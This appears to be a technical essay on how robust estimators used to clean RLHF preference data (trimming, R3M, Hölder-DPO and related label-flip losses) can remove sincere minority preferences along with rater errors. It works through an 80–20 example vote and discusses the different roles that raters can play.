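# Removing outlier raters from human feedback without removing minority preferences

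## Why raters disagree, and what robust estimation assumes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to fit a language model to what people want from it. A developer shows a rater a prompt and two of a model's outputs, and the rater picks the better one. The developer then uses many thousands of these pairwise comparisons, from many raters, to train the model further. Raters often disagree. Some click without reading, some misunderstand the instructions, a few may want to push the model in a direction of their own, and some simply want different things from the model.

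Statisticians have long handled suspect data points with robust estimators, which fit the bulk of the data and give little or no weight to points that fit badly. Researchers have applied these estimators to human feedback, where they can exclude raters only because few others share their views. To see why, it helps to know how votes become training signals and what robust estimators assume.

### From comparisons to a reward model

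Politeness, tone and safety have no single correct example, so developers ask for comparisons. People often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

The usual way to turn choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry's formal version of 1952, and it has a long history in sports rankings and psychometrics. Each output has a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers output A to output B depends only on the gap between their scores:

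P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give each option a one-half chance of being chosen, and a wider gap brings the higher-scored option's chance closer to 1. Suppose 100 raters compare A with B and 80 choose A. The gap that best fits the votes is the one at which the formula gives 0.8. The odds for A are then 80 to 20, or 4, and since the odds equal e raised to the gap, the gap is ln 4, about 1.39. Comparisons fix only the differences between scores, so A and B could score 1.39 and 0 or, equally well, 11.39 and 10.

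A training set seldom contains a hundred votes on the same pair, and the developer also needs scores for outputs that nobody has rated. The developer therefore fits a function, called the reward model, instead of a list of scores. Usually the developer takes a pretrained language model, replaces its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjusts the network until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the language model further to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

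The strength of that penalty, which Liu and colleagues write as τ, matters a good deal to anyone in a minority. In the exact solution of the training problem, the odds of producing A instead of B grow by a factor of e^(gap/τ). With τ = 1, an 80–20 vote multiplies the odds by 4. With τ = 0.1, it multiplies them by 4^10, a little over a million. Ordinary averaging can therefore make a model almost stop producing B, even though a fifth of the raters chose it and nobody removed a vote, and trimming adds to that loss.

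Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one. Its loss still comes from the Bradley–Terry formula, with the language model's probabilities in place of the scores, so it has the same problem of fitting one scale to many people.

That trouble comes from assuming that all raters share one score for each output. Any two raters who see the same pair then have the same chance of choosing A, and any difference between their choices is luck. Liu and colleagues describe a common extension that also gives each rater a reliability number, β, which multiplies the gap between the two scores. A rater with a high β follows the shared scores closely, and a rater with a β near zero chooses almost at random. But raters can still differ only in reliability, so someone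 who consistently prefers what the others reject gets a negative β, as if that person were reading the shared scale backwards.

### What a robust estimator takes for granted

*Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives a small example of why robust methods are useful. Five measurements of a length are 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28, and their mean is 6.29. If a misplaced decimal point turns the fourth into 63.1, the mean jumps to 17.65, while the median stays at 6.28. The median is a robust estimator, meaning that a limited share of bad data can change it only a little.

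An estimator's breakdown point measures how much bad data it can tolerate. It is the smallest share of the data that someone would have to replace to move the estimate as far as they liked. Replacing one value is enough to do this to the mean. The median has a breakdown point of about one half, and no sensible estimator does better, because when most of the data are bad, the bad points could be mistaken for the good ones.

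Trimming is the most direct way to get this protection. In least trimmed squares, Rousseeuw's method for fitting a line, the analyst first chooses how many points, h, the line must fit, and the procedure finds the line with the smallest total squared error over its h best-fitting points. If h is 75 out of 100, the other 25 points don't affect the line, however far from it they lie. For human feedback, trimming means dropping the raters or comparisons that fit the estimate worst. Downweighting keeps them but reduces their influence, and some robust losses reduce it so much that the effect is close to removal.

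Behind these methods stands the contamination model, an assumption about where the data come from. In the version that Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) attribute to the statistician Peter Huber in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, the data follow the mixture

P = (1 − ε)X + εN

where X is the distribution that the analyst wants to learn about, N is an arbitrary bad one, and ε, the share of bad data, is below one half. Points from X are inliers and the rest are outliers. Diakonikolas and Kane work mostly with a harsher version, in which an adversary looks at the whole sample and then replaces up to a share ε of it with any points at all.

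Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, use the same mixture for preference data. A share 1 − ε of the comparisons comes from a clean distribution that follows a single underlying reward function, and a share ε comes from a distribution in which the winner and loser are swapped. They describe crowdsourced feedback as "often noisy" and give the example of raters who prefer less desirable responses. Because the model defines desirability by one reward function for everybody, any vote against that function counts as a flipped label, whether the rater was tired and clicked the wrong button or thinks the other raters are mistaken.

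The mixture requires only that N be the smaller part, so N can include honest opinions as well as errors. A robust method may therefore treat any group of raters smaller than the assumed ε as bad data, because the majority defines what counts as good. The value of ε is usually the analyst's assumption too. If the analyst allows for 25% contamination, a group that makes up 20% of the raters falls within that allowance.

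The composition of the rater pool matters just as much. If the developer recruits 300 more people who share the taste of the 20 raters who chose B, the count changes from 80 to 20 in favor of A to 320 to 80 in favor of B. With the same method and the same ε, the voters for A are now the 20% that looks like contamination, although nobody has changed their mind.

Rousseeuw and Hubert plot the surface temperature and light intensity of 47 stars in one cluster. Most lie along a rising band, but four giant stars pull the ordinary least-squares line so far that it slopes downwards. The trimmed line follows the band and leaves the giants far from it, so they are easy to spot. The giants are correct observations of a different kind of star, and Rousseeuw and Hubert advise investigating such points rather than simply deleting them. A pipeline that finds and removes outliers in a single step gives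 nobody a chance to ask what they were. For data about people, the survey *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2021) warns that removing noisy data from an already biased dataset can make the bias worse by taking too much from an underrepresented group.

### One tally, three worlds

The vote of 80 for A and 20 for B can come about in very different ways. Three are enough to show the difficulty, and the report uses this vote as its example from here on.

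In world 1, every rater leans towards A but picks B one time in five. The twenty votes for B are noise, meaning answers that vary without any standing preference behind them. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) list the usual causes, including lapses of attention, unclear guidelines, mistakes, and fatigue from long or complex tasks. Here the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, and the gap of 1.39 accurately describes each of the hundred raters. Chance determines which raters are among the twenty, and another hundred raters of the same sort would typically cast between 12 and 28 votes for B. It makes sense to fit one score from all the votes and to collect more if the estimate is too uncertain. Removing the twenty would discard people who are no different from the other eighty and would exaggerate A's lead.

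In world 2, eighty raters prefer A and twenty sincerely prefer B. For example, the prompt might ask what to do about an ageing parent, with A recommending a care home and B recommending taking the parent in. The twenty might come from families where taking the parent in is the obvious choice. They hold a minority preference, a choice that a smaller group makes sincerely and would make again, and the comparison is a contested item. Kraus and Kroll call this kind of disagreement "signal" and expect it wherever raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experience to answer. The gap of 1.39 doesn't describe any rater in this world, because none of them favours A by four to one. The developer should keep the twenty votes and work out what a model ought to do when people sincerely prefer different answers.

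In world 3, twenty adversarial raters have agreed beforehand to vote for B, whatever they think of it, to change the trained model. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) model this behaviour in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each rater has a true reward function but may answer according to a different one if that brings the final model closer to what the rater wants. One of their examples is raters who systematically misreport to reinforce narratives they favour. Such votes are poor evidence of which output the twenty find better, so the developer should remove them.

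Sincere dissent and manipulation are easy to confuse. An adversarial rater usually has real preferences too, and they may well be unpopular, but the vote is disqualified because it is insincere. Twenty members of one congregation who all choose B because they think B is better belong in world 2, however much their votes look like a campaign.

The harm from misjudging the twenty voters for B depends on why they voted that way. If they are sincere, removing them erases a fifth of the raters on the question where they differ from the rest. If they are campaigners, keeping them gives the campaign a fifth of the vote. If their votes were only slips, a developer who builds a separate version of the model for them is serving a preference they do not have.

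The developer cannot tell from the tally alone which of these mistakes they risk making. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) point out in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that the same vote share can come from stable differences between people, from passing randomness, or from raters who have no preference but are forced to choose between two outputs. In the running example, if 60 raters prefer A and the other 40 have no preference and toss a coin, the expected count is again 80 to 20, and the right response might be to ask a better question. Collecting more votes of the same kind does not help, because a thousand raters would give roughly 800 to 200 in each case. Real datasets are messier, because the 20 may include a few careless people, a few sincere ones and a few with an agenda.

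### Disagreement as part of the target

How to handle sincere dissent depends on what the model is for. One family of approaches is called pluralistic alignment. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adopts Sorensen and colleagues' definition of it as creating language models that can represent a diverse set of human values and perspectives. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) write that this approach makes human disagreement part of the target, whereas the usual pipeline averages it away as noise.

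They distinguish three forms of pluralism. Asked whether an ageing parent should move into a care home or live with family, an Overton-pluralistic model, named after the range of views considered acceptable in public debate, would present both options. A steerably pluralistic model would answer from a particular perspective when the user specifies one. A distributionally pluralistic model would recommend the family home about one time in five if one in five people in the population it is meant to match favour that option.

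All of these need the twenty votes, or some other record of what the twenty think. But the commitment to pluralism does not settle whether to keep the votes, because the developer still has to find out who the twenty are. A model that matched the shares would repeat the campaigners' message in a fifth of its answers in world 3, and would reproduce its raters' lapses of attention in world 1.

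## What trimming and robust losses do to a consistent minority

Suppose that the twenty votes for B are sincere, as in world 2, but the developer cannot know this and fits the 80–20 vote with a robust method. Plain trimming is the simplest choice. R3M, from 2024, corrects suspicious comparisons instead of dropping them, and Fujisawa and colleagues' Hölder-DPO replaces the DPO loss. None of the papers behind these methods works through such a vote, so the calculations below are original. They apply the published formulas to one comparison with a hundred votes, for which the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit gives A a share of 80%.

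### Trimming

Trimming removes the votes that fit the model worst. The usual measure of fit is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the vote. Under the ordinary fit, a vote for A has a loss of −ln 0.8, or 0.22, and a vote for B has a loss of −ln 0.2, or 1.61. The twenty votes for B are therefore the worst-fitting 20%, and a developer who trims 20% removes exactly those votes. The tally becomes 80 to 0, A's fitted share rises to 100%, and the score gap grows until something outside the data, such as the end of training, stops it. Trimming 10% removes ten of the twenty votes for B and leaves 80 to 10, which gives A 88.9%.

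A small trimming share protects a minority less than one might expect, because dissent is concentrated on a few questions. Take 1,000 votes, 800 of them on uncontested items where 98% of raters agree and 200 on contested items that split 80–20. The first group contains 16 dissenting votes, probably slips, and the second contains 40. The slips fit worst and go first, and the 40 come next. A developer who trims 5.6% of the data has removed every dissenting vote on every contested item. The minority raters are all still in the dataset, since their votes on uncontested items remain, so a count of raters would show nothing wrong. (A filter that scores whole raters has the opposite fault, and loses their uncontested votes too.)

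### R3M

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keep the Bradley–Terry model and add a separate correction δ to each comparison:

P(winner preferred to loser) = σ(r(winner) − r(loser) + δ)

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. They describe δ as the annotator's bias, and they list personal bias among the causes of incorrect labels, next to ambiguous context and lack of training. A rater with a settled but unusual view is, on this definition, a source of corruption.

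The method assumes that most corrections are zero, and it charges a penalty of λ for each unit of δ. The training algorithm alternates between two steps. It holds the scores fixed and finds the best δ for each comparison, then holds δ fixed and adjusts the scores. The first step has an exact solution:

δ = max{ln(1/λ − 1) − (r(winner) − r(loser)), 0}

The effect on a minority follows from this formula. A vote's pull is the strength with which it pushes the score gap in its own direction. In a Bradley–Terry fit, the pull equals one minus the probability that the model gives to the vote, so a vote with a probability of 20% has a pull of 0.8. Putting the formula back into the model shows that whenever δ is positive, the corrected probability is exactly 1 − λ, which makes the pull λ. Votes with a probability above 1 − λ need no correction and have a pull below λ, so no vote's pull can exceed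 λ, however low its original probability.

With λ = 0.1, the twenty votes for B pull with a combined strength of 20 × 0.1 = 2. The fit settles where the eighty votes for A pull equally hard the other way, at 2/80 = 0.025 each, so the model gives A a probability of 97.5%. The score gap rises from 1.39 to 3.66, and B's predicted probability falls from 20% to 2.5%.

That λ is harsh. Bukharin and colleagues used 0.1 in some simulated-robot runs, but for language tasks they tried values between 0.65 and 0.85. On the 80–20 vote, the fitted share for A is 1 − λ/4 for any λ up to 0.8, and the ordinary 80% above that. A λ of 0.65 gives 83.75%, so R3M as tuned for language would hardly disturb a minority of this size on an isolated comparison. How much it erases depends on λ, which developers usually choose by the quality of the final model.

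### Hölder-DPO

Hölder-DPO has a stronger effect. Let σ now stand for the probability that the model gives to a recorded vote. The loss for that vote, as Fujisawa and colleagues print it and as their code computes it, is

−(1 + γ)σ^γ + γσ^(1+γ)

where γ is a setting that controls how aggressively the loss discounts improbable votes. Differentiating with respect to the score gap gives a pull proportional to σ^γ(1 − σ)², where ordinary DPO has 1 − σ. The factor σ^γ is what weakens votes that the model finds unlikely.

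If p is the fitted share for A, the two camps balance when

80 · p^γ(1 − p)² = 20 · (1 − p)^γ p²

For γ = 1 this reduces to 80(1 − p) = 20p, so p is 0.8 and the minority keeps its full share. For γ = 2, the default, both sides contain the same factor p²(1 − p)², so a vote for A and a vote for B always have equal influence. The 80 votes then outweigh the 20 at every value of p, and the fit goes to 100%. A 51 to 49 vote would also give 100%. For γ = 1.5, the fit is 94%.

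Fujisawa and colleagues also use the fitted model to estimate how much of a dataset is contaminated. Their estimate of the clean share simplifies to the average of σ^γ times the average of σ, divided by the average of σ^(1+γ), where σ is the model's probability for a vote. Once the fit has reached 100–0, every vote for A has σ = 1 and every vote for B has σ = 0, so all three averages are 0.8. The estimated clean share is therefore 0.8 and the estimated contamination is 20%, the size of the minority. The algorithm then removes the 20% of votes with the lowest probability, which are the twenty votes for B.

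Part of this effect comes from an approximation. The divergence behind the loss would return the true 80% on a two-way question if the developer computed it over both possible answers. The printed loss instead averages over the recorded votes, and Fujisawa and colleagues list this coarse approximation as a limitation. An older method, distributionally robust DPO (Dr. DPO), has a similar effect, and it also gives less weight to comparisons with a high loss. With its temperature set to 1, as in the experiments of *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), it amounts to maximizing the average probability of the recorded votes. On the 80–20 vote, that average is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for the majority answer, and it is largest at p = 1. The 2026 paper warns that a high loss can come from a clean but difficult comparison.

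| Procedure | Setting | Fitted share for A |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | none | 80% |
| Trimming | worst 10% | 88.9% |
| Trimming | worst 20% | 100% |
| R3M | λ = 0.65 | 83.75% |
| R3M | λ = 0.1 | 97.5% |
| Hölder-DPO | γ = 1 | 80% |
| Hölder-DPO | γ = 2 (default) | 100% |
| Dr. DPO | temperature 1 | 100% |

Fujisawa and colleagues wanted their loss to be redescending, meaning that a data point's influence first rises, then falls back towards zero as the point moves further from the fit. In their version, the influence of a flipped vote must vanish as the model's preference for the other output grows without limit. They prove that ordinary DPO and four of its variants, including Dr. DPO, lack this property. When the model gives a vote a probability near zero, the vote pulls with a strength near 1 under ordinary DPO, and R3M holds that strength at λ. Under Hölder-DPO with γ =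 2, a vote pulls hardest when the model gives it a probability of 50%. Its pull drops to 41% of that maximum when the probability is 20%, to less than 4% when it is 5%, and to less than 0.2% when it is 1%.

Giving less weight to data that fits the model poorly is the right way to treat a misplaced decimal point. With a minority preference, it creates a loop: the more the model favors the majority, the less the minority's votes count, and the model then favors the majority even more. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, ran into this loop as an engineering problem. Reducing the weight of some comparisons enlarged the model's margins on the next pass, so a fixed cut-off flagged more and more of the data. They rescale the margins on each pass to keep the cut-off steady.

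### When one network scores everything

In real training, where most pairs have a single vote, a vote looks like an outlier if it contradicts what the network has learned from other comparisons. The hundred votes in the example could come from a hundred prompts about ageing parents, each with one output that recommends a care home and one that recommends the family. If the network treats the prompts alike, the same arithmetic applies. However, the network moves toward the 100% figures and may not reach them, because it trains for a limited time, is penalized for moving away from its starting point, and has to fit many other questions with the same parameters.

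Shared parameters can also protect a minority's votes from a robust loss. The network's input is the prompt and the two outputs, with no information about who voted. If most of the twenty raters' votes are on prompts in a language that only they read, they are the majority on those prompts, so the network learns to favor B there and a robust loss leaves their votes alone. If the developer assigns prompts at random, the same people are a fifth of the raters everywhere, and nothing in the text predicts when a vote will go to B. The minority preferences most at risk are therefore those that come from the raters' own lives and can't be predicted from the text.

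Luo and colleagues analyze a related contrast in a simple linear model. When label flips are random and the comparisons are spread symmetrically, ordinary DPO should still find the right direction, and the flips only shrink the score gaps. When flips depend on some feature of the comparison, even a minority of them can change the direction, and a robust fit that starts from the wrong direction stays close to it. Their simulations support this. Under random flips, the average angle between the fitted and the true direction was 0.383 for DPO and 0.378 for their own method, so almost all of the improvement came from the size of the gaps. Under feature-dependent flips, the angle was 0.591 for DPO and 0.566 for their method, compared with 0.153 for a fit on the correct labels. A robust loss can therefore erase scattered dissent while leaving most of a systematic distortion in place.

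Studies of other kinds of model have found similar effects. *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (2026) found that trimmed least squares did better than unweighted regression when the noise was equally likely in every direction, but much worse when the errors all leaned one way. With classifiers, *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training* (2021) showed that discarding high-loss samples as noise removed more samples from one group than from any other and made the bias worse. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) divided an image dataset into a 70% majority and a 30% minority. With training methods designed for noisy labels, the model's stated probabilities stayed accurate for the majority until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, but became less accurate for the minority even at low error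 rates.

### What the guarantees cover

Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M can recover the true scores despite corrupted votes. In their setting, which has a finite list of prompts and outputs, the squared error of the scores is at most a constant times

(4s + Ck)/n

where n is the number of comparisons, s the number of corrupted ones, k the number of prompt–output combinations and C another constant. If s is no larger than k, the error shrinks as fast as it would with clean data. But the method's claim to recover the scores as data accumulate requires s to grow more slowly than n. If s grew like the square root of n, a dataset of 100 comparisons could contain 10 corrupted ones, and a dataset of a million could contain 1,000, or 0.1%. A minority of fixed share breaks this condition. One fifth of a million votes is 200,000, the ratio s/n stays at 0.2, and the bound never falls below a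 fixed level however much data the developer collects. Luo and colleagues raise the same objection on behalf of ordinary errors, since the share of wrong labels does not shrink in a larger dataset either.

The theorem also does not cover the settings at which R3M changes the minority's share. It sets the penalty to 1/n in a formula that averages the likelihood, but not the penalty, over the n comparisons. This corresponds to λ = 1 in the update rule above, where every correction is zero and R3M is identical to the ordinary fit.

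Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how well any method can detect flipped votes. Even an analyst who knows the true score gap, judging from one vote that was equally likely beforehand to be flipped or not, will be wrong at least 1/(1 + e^|gap|) of the time. For an 80–20 vote, where the gap is 1.39, that is 20%. To be sure of finding every flip among n comparisons with one vote each, the analyst needs gaps of about ln n, or true odds of roughly n to 1. For 20,000 comparisons, honest raters would have to split about 20,000 to 1 on each question, so single votes allow reliable detection only where there is practically no sincere minority to confuse with the errors.

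### Where robust losses work

If all hundred raters prefer A and twenty of them click the wrong button, the tally is also 80 to 20. The correct estimate of A's support is now close to 100%, so the ordinary fit understates A's lead, while Hölder-DPO gets it right. Developers have reason to worry about such errors, since *PORT* (2026), a recent paper on robust training, repeats an estimate that 20–40% of the annotations in commonly used preference datasets contain labeling errors. Robust losses help against these slips, and the experiments with artificially flipped labels are convincing.

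In the first experiment, Fujisawa and colleagues had a small language model write several continuations of the opening words of film reviews. They used a sentiment classifier as the true reward function and kept only pairs with a clear difference in reward, which left 10,000 clean pairs for training. They then flipped 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels at random. Hölder-DPO had a higher average reward than ordinary DPO and three robust variants at every level, and its reward fell only slightly as more labels were flipped. Its estimates of the share of flipped labels were accurate up to 20%, then levelled off.

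Hölder-DPO also won most often in a repeat of the test on about 42,500 dialogue comparisons from a cleaned version of HH, Anthropic's dataset of human judgments on how helpful and harmless an assistant's answers are. A GPT-4 model judged each new answer against the preferred one in the test set. Hölder-DPO also identified the flipped labels almost perfectly. In a multilingual dataset with 40% of labels flipped, its win rate was 63.1% against 58.0% for DPO on one mid-sized model, and 64.7% against 60.2% on another.

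R3M also did well. In 26 of 27 combinations of simulated robot, noise type and noise level, it matched the true reward function more closely than standard training did, as measured by the resulting robot's performance. For one of the noise types, Bukharin and colleagues simulated shortsighted raters, who give the most weight to the last moments of a clip. This is a stable preference. It counts as corruption only because the simulator has a true reward function to compare it with, which developers who collect opinions about ageing parents do not have.

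### Losses that reverse a vote

Several losses introduced since late 2025 go further than removal and can train the model on the opposite of what the rater chose. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) assumes that all raters share one "general human intention model" and that external factors flip some of their labels. Its method estimates a flip probability for each comparison from the length of the outputs, how predictable the text is and the model's own margin. When the estimate exceeds one half, the training signal changes direction. These features are the same for a vote for A and a vote for B on the same pair, so the method fits the 80–20 vote equally well with no flips and a true share of 80%, or with 20% flips and a true share of 100%. Only patterns across other comparisons can favor one explanation over the other.

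*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) sorts each vote by how far the model's margin agrees with it. The more the margin contradicts a vote, the more the loss trains on the reversed label. A pair with a margin in the middle is more likely to count as a tie, for which the loss discourages any large gap. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, the method had the highest average win rate against DPO, at 60.5%, while the runner-up had 55.5%. The tie option would soften the treatment of some contested items, but it teaches the model that neither output is better, even though the majority and the minority each prefer one.

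Luo and colleagues give each comparison a weight between 1 and 0. At 1 the vote counts in full, at one half it has no effect, and at 0 it counts for the other answer. If all twenty votes for B reached 0, the effective tally would be 100 to 0 for A, compared with 80 to 0 after trimming. Both give A the whole share, but in a shared network the reversed votes also push the model's answers to similar questions towards the kind of output these raters rejected. In their language-model experiments, Luo and colleagues chose more cautious settings that reduced the weights without reversing any votes. Even so, between a quarter and a half of the comparisons flagged after two passes had been flipped, and the rest had their original labels.

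The new method still beat ordinary DPO by a wide margin. On a scale where 50% matches DPO trained on clean labels, ordinary DPO fell from 45.9% to 34.5% as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, while the new method rose from 53.4% to 55.1%. The method from *PLC-DPO* did about as well, averaging 54.0% against the new method's 54.1%, although its corrections landed on flipped labels no more often than chance would predict. A better model after correction is therefore weak evidence that the corrected labels were wrong.

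### What the removed labels were

That caveat matters most for the experiment on real data. Fujisawa and colleagues applied Hölder-DPO to the original HH data, with no added flips, and it estimated that about 25% of the comparisons were contaminated. They removed the suspected comparisons and retrained with several methods. Every method had a higher win rate than before, as judged by GPT-4, and ordinary DPO on the reduced data beat Hölder-DPO on the full data.

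The 25% estimate is unstable. In the film-review experiment with 40% real flips, the estimate was 24% at γ = 2 and 44% at γ = 8. Bukharin and colleagues also trained on HH, and R3M gave a nonzero correction to only 1.2% of the comparisons. Some difference is expected because the two teams used different base models and losses, but a twentyfold difference suggests that the estimate depends heavily on the settings.

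Fujisawa and colleagues inspected the removed comparisons by hand. Many involved requests that a model should refuse, and both outputs complied. In their two printed examples, one user asks how to take cocaine and another asks where to hide a camera or tracker among someone's belongings. In each case the rater had rejected the slightly more informative output. The researchers call this a flipped label, because the more informative output should be preferred if raters are judging helpfulness.

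However, HH covers harmlessness as well as helpfulness. A rater who finds both outputs unacceptable and picks the one that gives away less is applying the harmlessness criterion correctly, and would probably make the same choice again. The model had learned that more information is usually better, so votes that followed a different rule on dangerous requests looked like errors. Two examples can't show how much of the 25% consists of such votes. Removing these pairs may still be sensible, because the model learns to comply whichever output wins, and a pair containing a refusal would teach it more. But the fault is in the outputs, and calling the pair a "mislabel" attributes it to the rater.

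We also can't tell from the higher win rate whether the developer removed rating mistakes or sincere dissent. The win rate measures how often the judge prefers the model's answers, so if the judge shares the majority's taste, removing either will raise it.

Keeping the disagreement can even give better results on a different measure. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) describes an experiment that trained models on the same ratings, handled in five ways, and compared how far each reduced toxic output. Keeping every rating cut the toxicity score by 0.242, averaging the ratings by 0.229, taking the majority vote by 0.158, and keeping only the items on which all raters agreed by 0.039. Full agreement is a stricter filter than trimming the worst-fitting fifth, so the last figure doesn't carry over directly to Hölder-DPO,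 but it is evidence against the assumption that data become more useful as they become more unanimous.

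## Decide what the raters' answers are for

Whether the raters in the two HH examples made a mistake depends on whether they were asked about helpfulness or harm. An outlier is a point far from where it should be, so a developer has to decide what the answers should measure before calling any rater an outlier.

In the earlier 80–20 vote on the ageing parent, the eighty raters who chose the care home were wrong if their job was to apply a company guideline that favors family care. If the developer wants to know how many people favor each option, nobody is wrong, and the other twenty raters are a fifth of the result. If the care-home answer misstates the price of a care home, the developer can check that point against a price list, and the vote count hardly matters.

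A robust estimator measures only how far a rater is from the bulk of the votes. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, point out that people confuse two meanings of "bias". A rater far from the average label is biased in the statistical sense, but not necessarily prejudiced. A rater who belongs to the community under discussion may know more about it than the others, in which case the average label may reflect the other raters' prejudice.

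### Three roles for a rater

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three jobs that raters can be doing, and each gives dissent a different meaning.

Under *extension*, raters stand in for designers who have no time to judge every output themselves. The right answer is whatever the designers would have said, and they may overrule a rater freely. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and screened out raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Trimming is defensible here, but only if it compares raters with the designers' own answers. If most raters misread a guideline in the same way, trimming towards the majority removes the people who read it correctly, so agreement among raters is only an indirect check.

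When raters' answers serve as *evidence*, the raters know something that the designers don't. Sometimes this is a fact, such as whether a medication dose is right. Dissent may then be an error, agreement among competent raters is informative, and the developer should choose raters for their knowledge. At other times it is what a community believes or prefers. The exercise then resembles a poll, and disagreement is part of the result. Coyne advises against checking such answers with agreement scores or the designers' reference answers. Trimming an 80–20 vote to 80–0 would falsify the poll. The wording of the question also matters. A survey can show that a rater was wrong about whether most people in a town would find a joke offensive, but a rater's report of being offended is the kind of data that the survey collects.

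Under *authority*, raters help decide what the system should do, as a "mini-legislature". Their votes count because of whom they represent, so Coyne requires a random or representative pool and designers who have agreed to be bound by it. A dissenter has cast a losing vote, and removing someone for dissent is like expelling a member of parliament for voting with the opposition. Coyne notes that majority rule is easiest to defend when the losers can expect to win on other issues, and a group that always loses on the same kind of question can't expect that. Even so, being outvoted is better than being trimmed, because an outvoted fifth of the raters still limits how large the score gap becomes.

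Few rater pools qualify for the authority role. Coyne doubts that a lone annotator has any authority merely by being an annotator, and most datasets come from whoever signed up on a crowdwork platform. A developer who keeps such raters' dissenting votes in the name of democracy claims a legitimacy that the pool cannot give. Coyne warns that this can make the raters appear responsible for the model's behavior when the company still is.

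Pipelines also mix roles by accident. Coyne classifies HH as evidence because Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. The Hölder-DPO experiment then filtered those judgments by how well they fit the rest. Coyne uses the term "self-defeat" when a pipeline's features work against each other like this, for example when a developer seeks community standards and then drops raters who disagree with the designers.

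Pay can change a rater's role as well. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, describes workers who guess what the requester wants because they fear not being paid. These workers are acting as extensions of the designers, though a developer may think of them as independent witnesses, and their agreement is weak evidence about the question. Overly strict instructions can also produce high agreement. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a university team that achieved high agreement when sorting television programs by violence, using a scheme that put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as an action crime series.

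### The argument for trimming dissenters

Stated in full, the argument for trimming has three premises:

1. The comparison has one right answer.
2. Most raters track that answer.
3. A vote far from the majority is therefore probably an error.

Whether a comparison has one right answer depends on the task. Kraus and Kroll use a scale that starts with content anyone can observe, such as how often the name Susan appears in a document, where there is one right answer. The middle of the scale covers patterns that guidelines can define, though some cases remain ambiguous. The far end covers judgments that draw on the rater's own background, such as whether a remark is sexist, and these don't have one right answer.

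The assumption that a question has one right answer can also fail where people expect it to hold. *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) gives an example from a standard test of logical inference. A hundred raters read that technological advances generally come in waves, and judged whether it follows that advances in electronics come in waves. 82 said that it follows, 17 said that it could be true or false, and one said that it contradicts the first statement. The single vote for contradiction looks like a mistake. The 17 read the relation between "electronics" and "technological advances" differently, and their reading is defensible because "generally" allows exceptions.

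Factual questions can have two correct answers too. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963 with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. In the study, 20 Malaysian participants judged three answers to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt, and could accept as many answers as they liked. On 79% of prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more raters. But participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have met the same test. The study therefore doesn't show that raters fall into distinct camps, but it does show that people often find several answers acceptable, which a forced choice between two outputs hides. A rater who would have accepted either answer has made no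 error by picking the less popular one.

The premise that the majority of raters is usually right rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 raters each have a 60% chance of being right, independently of one another, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, that falls to about 2%. The premise therefore depends on the typical rater doing better than a coin toss, which isn't the case for some subjects. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) cites surveys in which the median respondent in rich countries underestimated the share of the world's children who are vaccinated. It also argues that raters without expertise judge quality by fluency, confidence and length. Such errors all lean the same way, which also breaks the independence assumption, so adding raters makes the wrong answer look more certain.

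The last premise, that distance signals error, holds only if competent and honest raters seldom end up far from the majority. This is plausible for items so clear that no reasonable person could disagree. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using such items as controls to check quality without punishing dissent. If a rater fails many of them, the developer has a reason to remove that rater that does not depend on how they voted on contested items.

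Even where all three premises hold, trimming adds little. Suppose A and B give different dates for an event, the two are equally likely beforehand, and each rater is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. If 100 raters then vote 80–20 for A, the odds that A is right are 1.5^60 to 1, or tens of billions to one, even counting the twenty dissenting votes. The developer can therefore train on A as the correct answer without removing any raters. The 80% in the Bradley–Terry fit is the share of votes for A, not the probability that A is true.

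### The argument for keeping them

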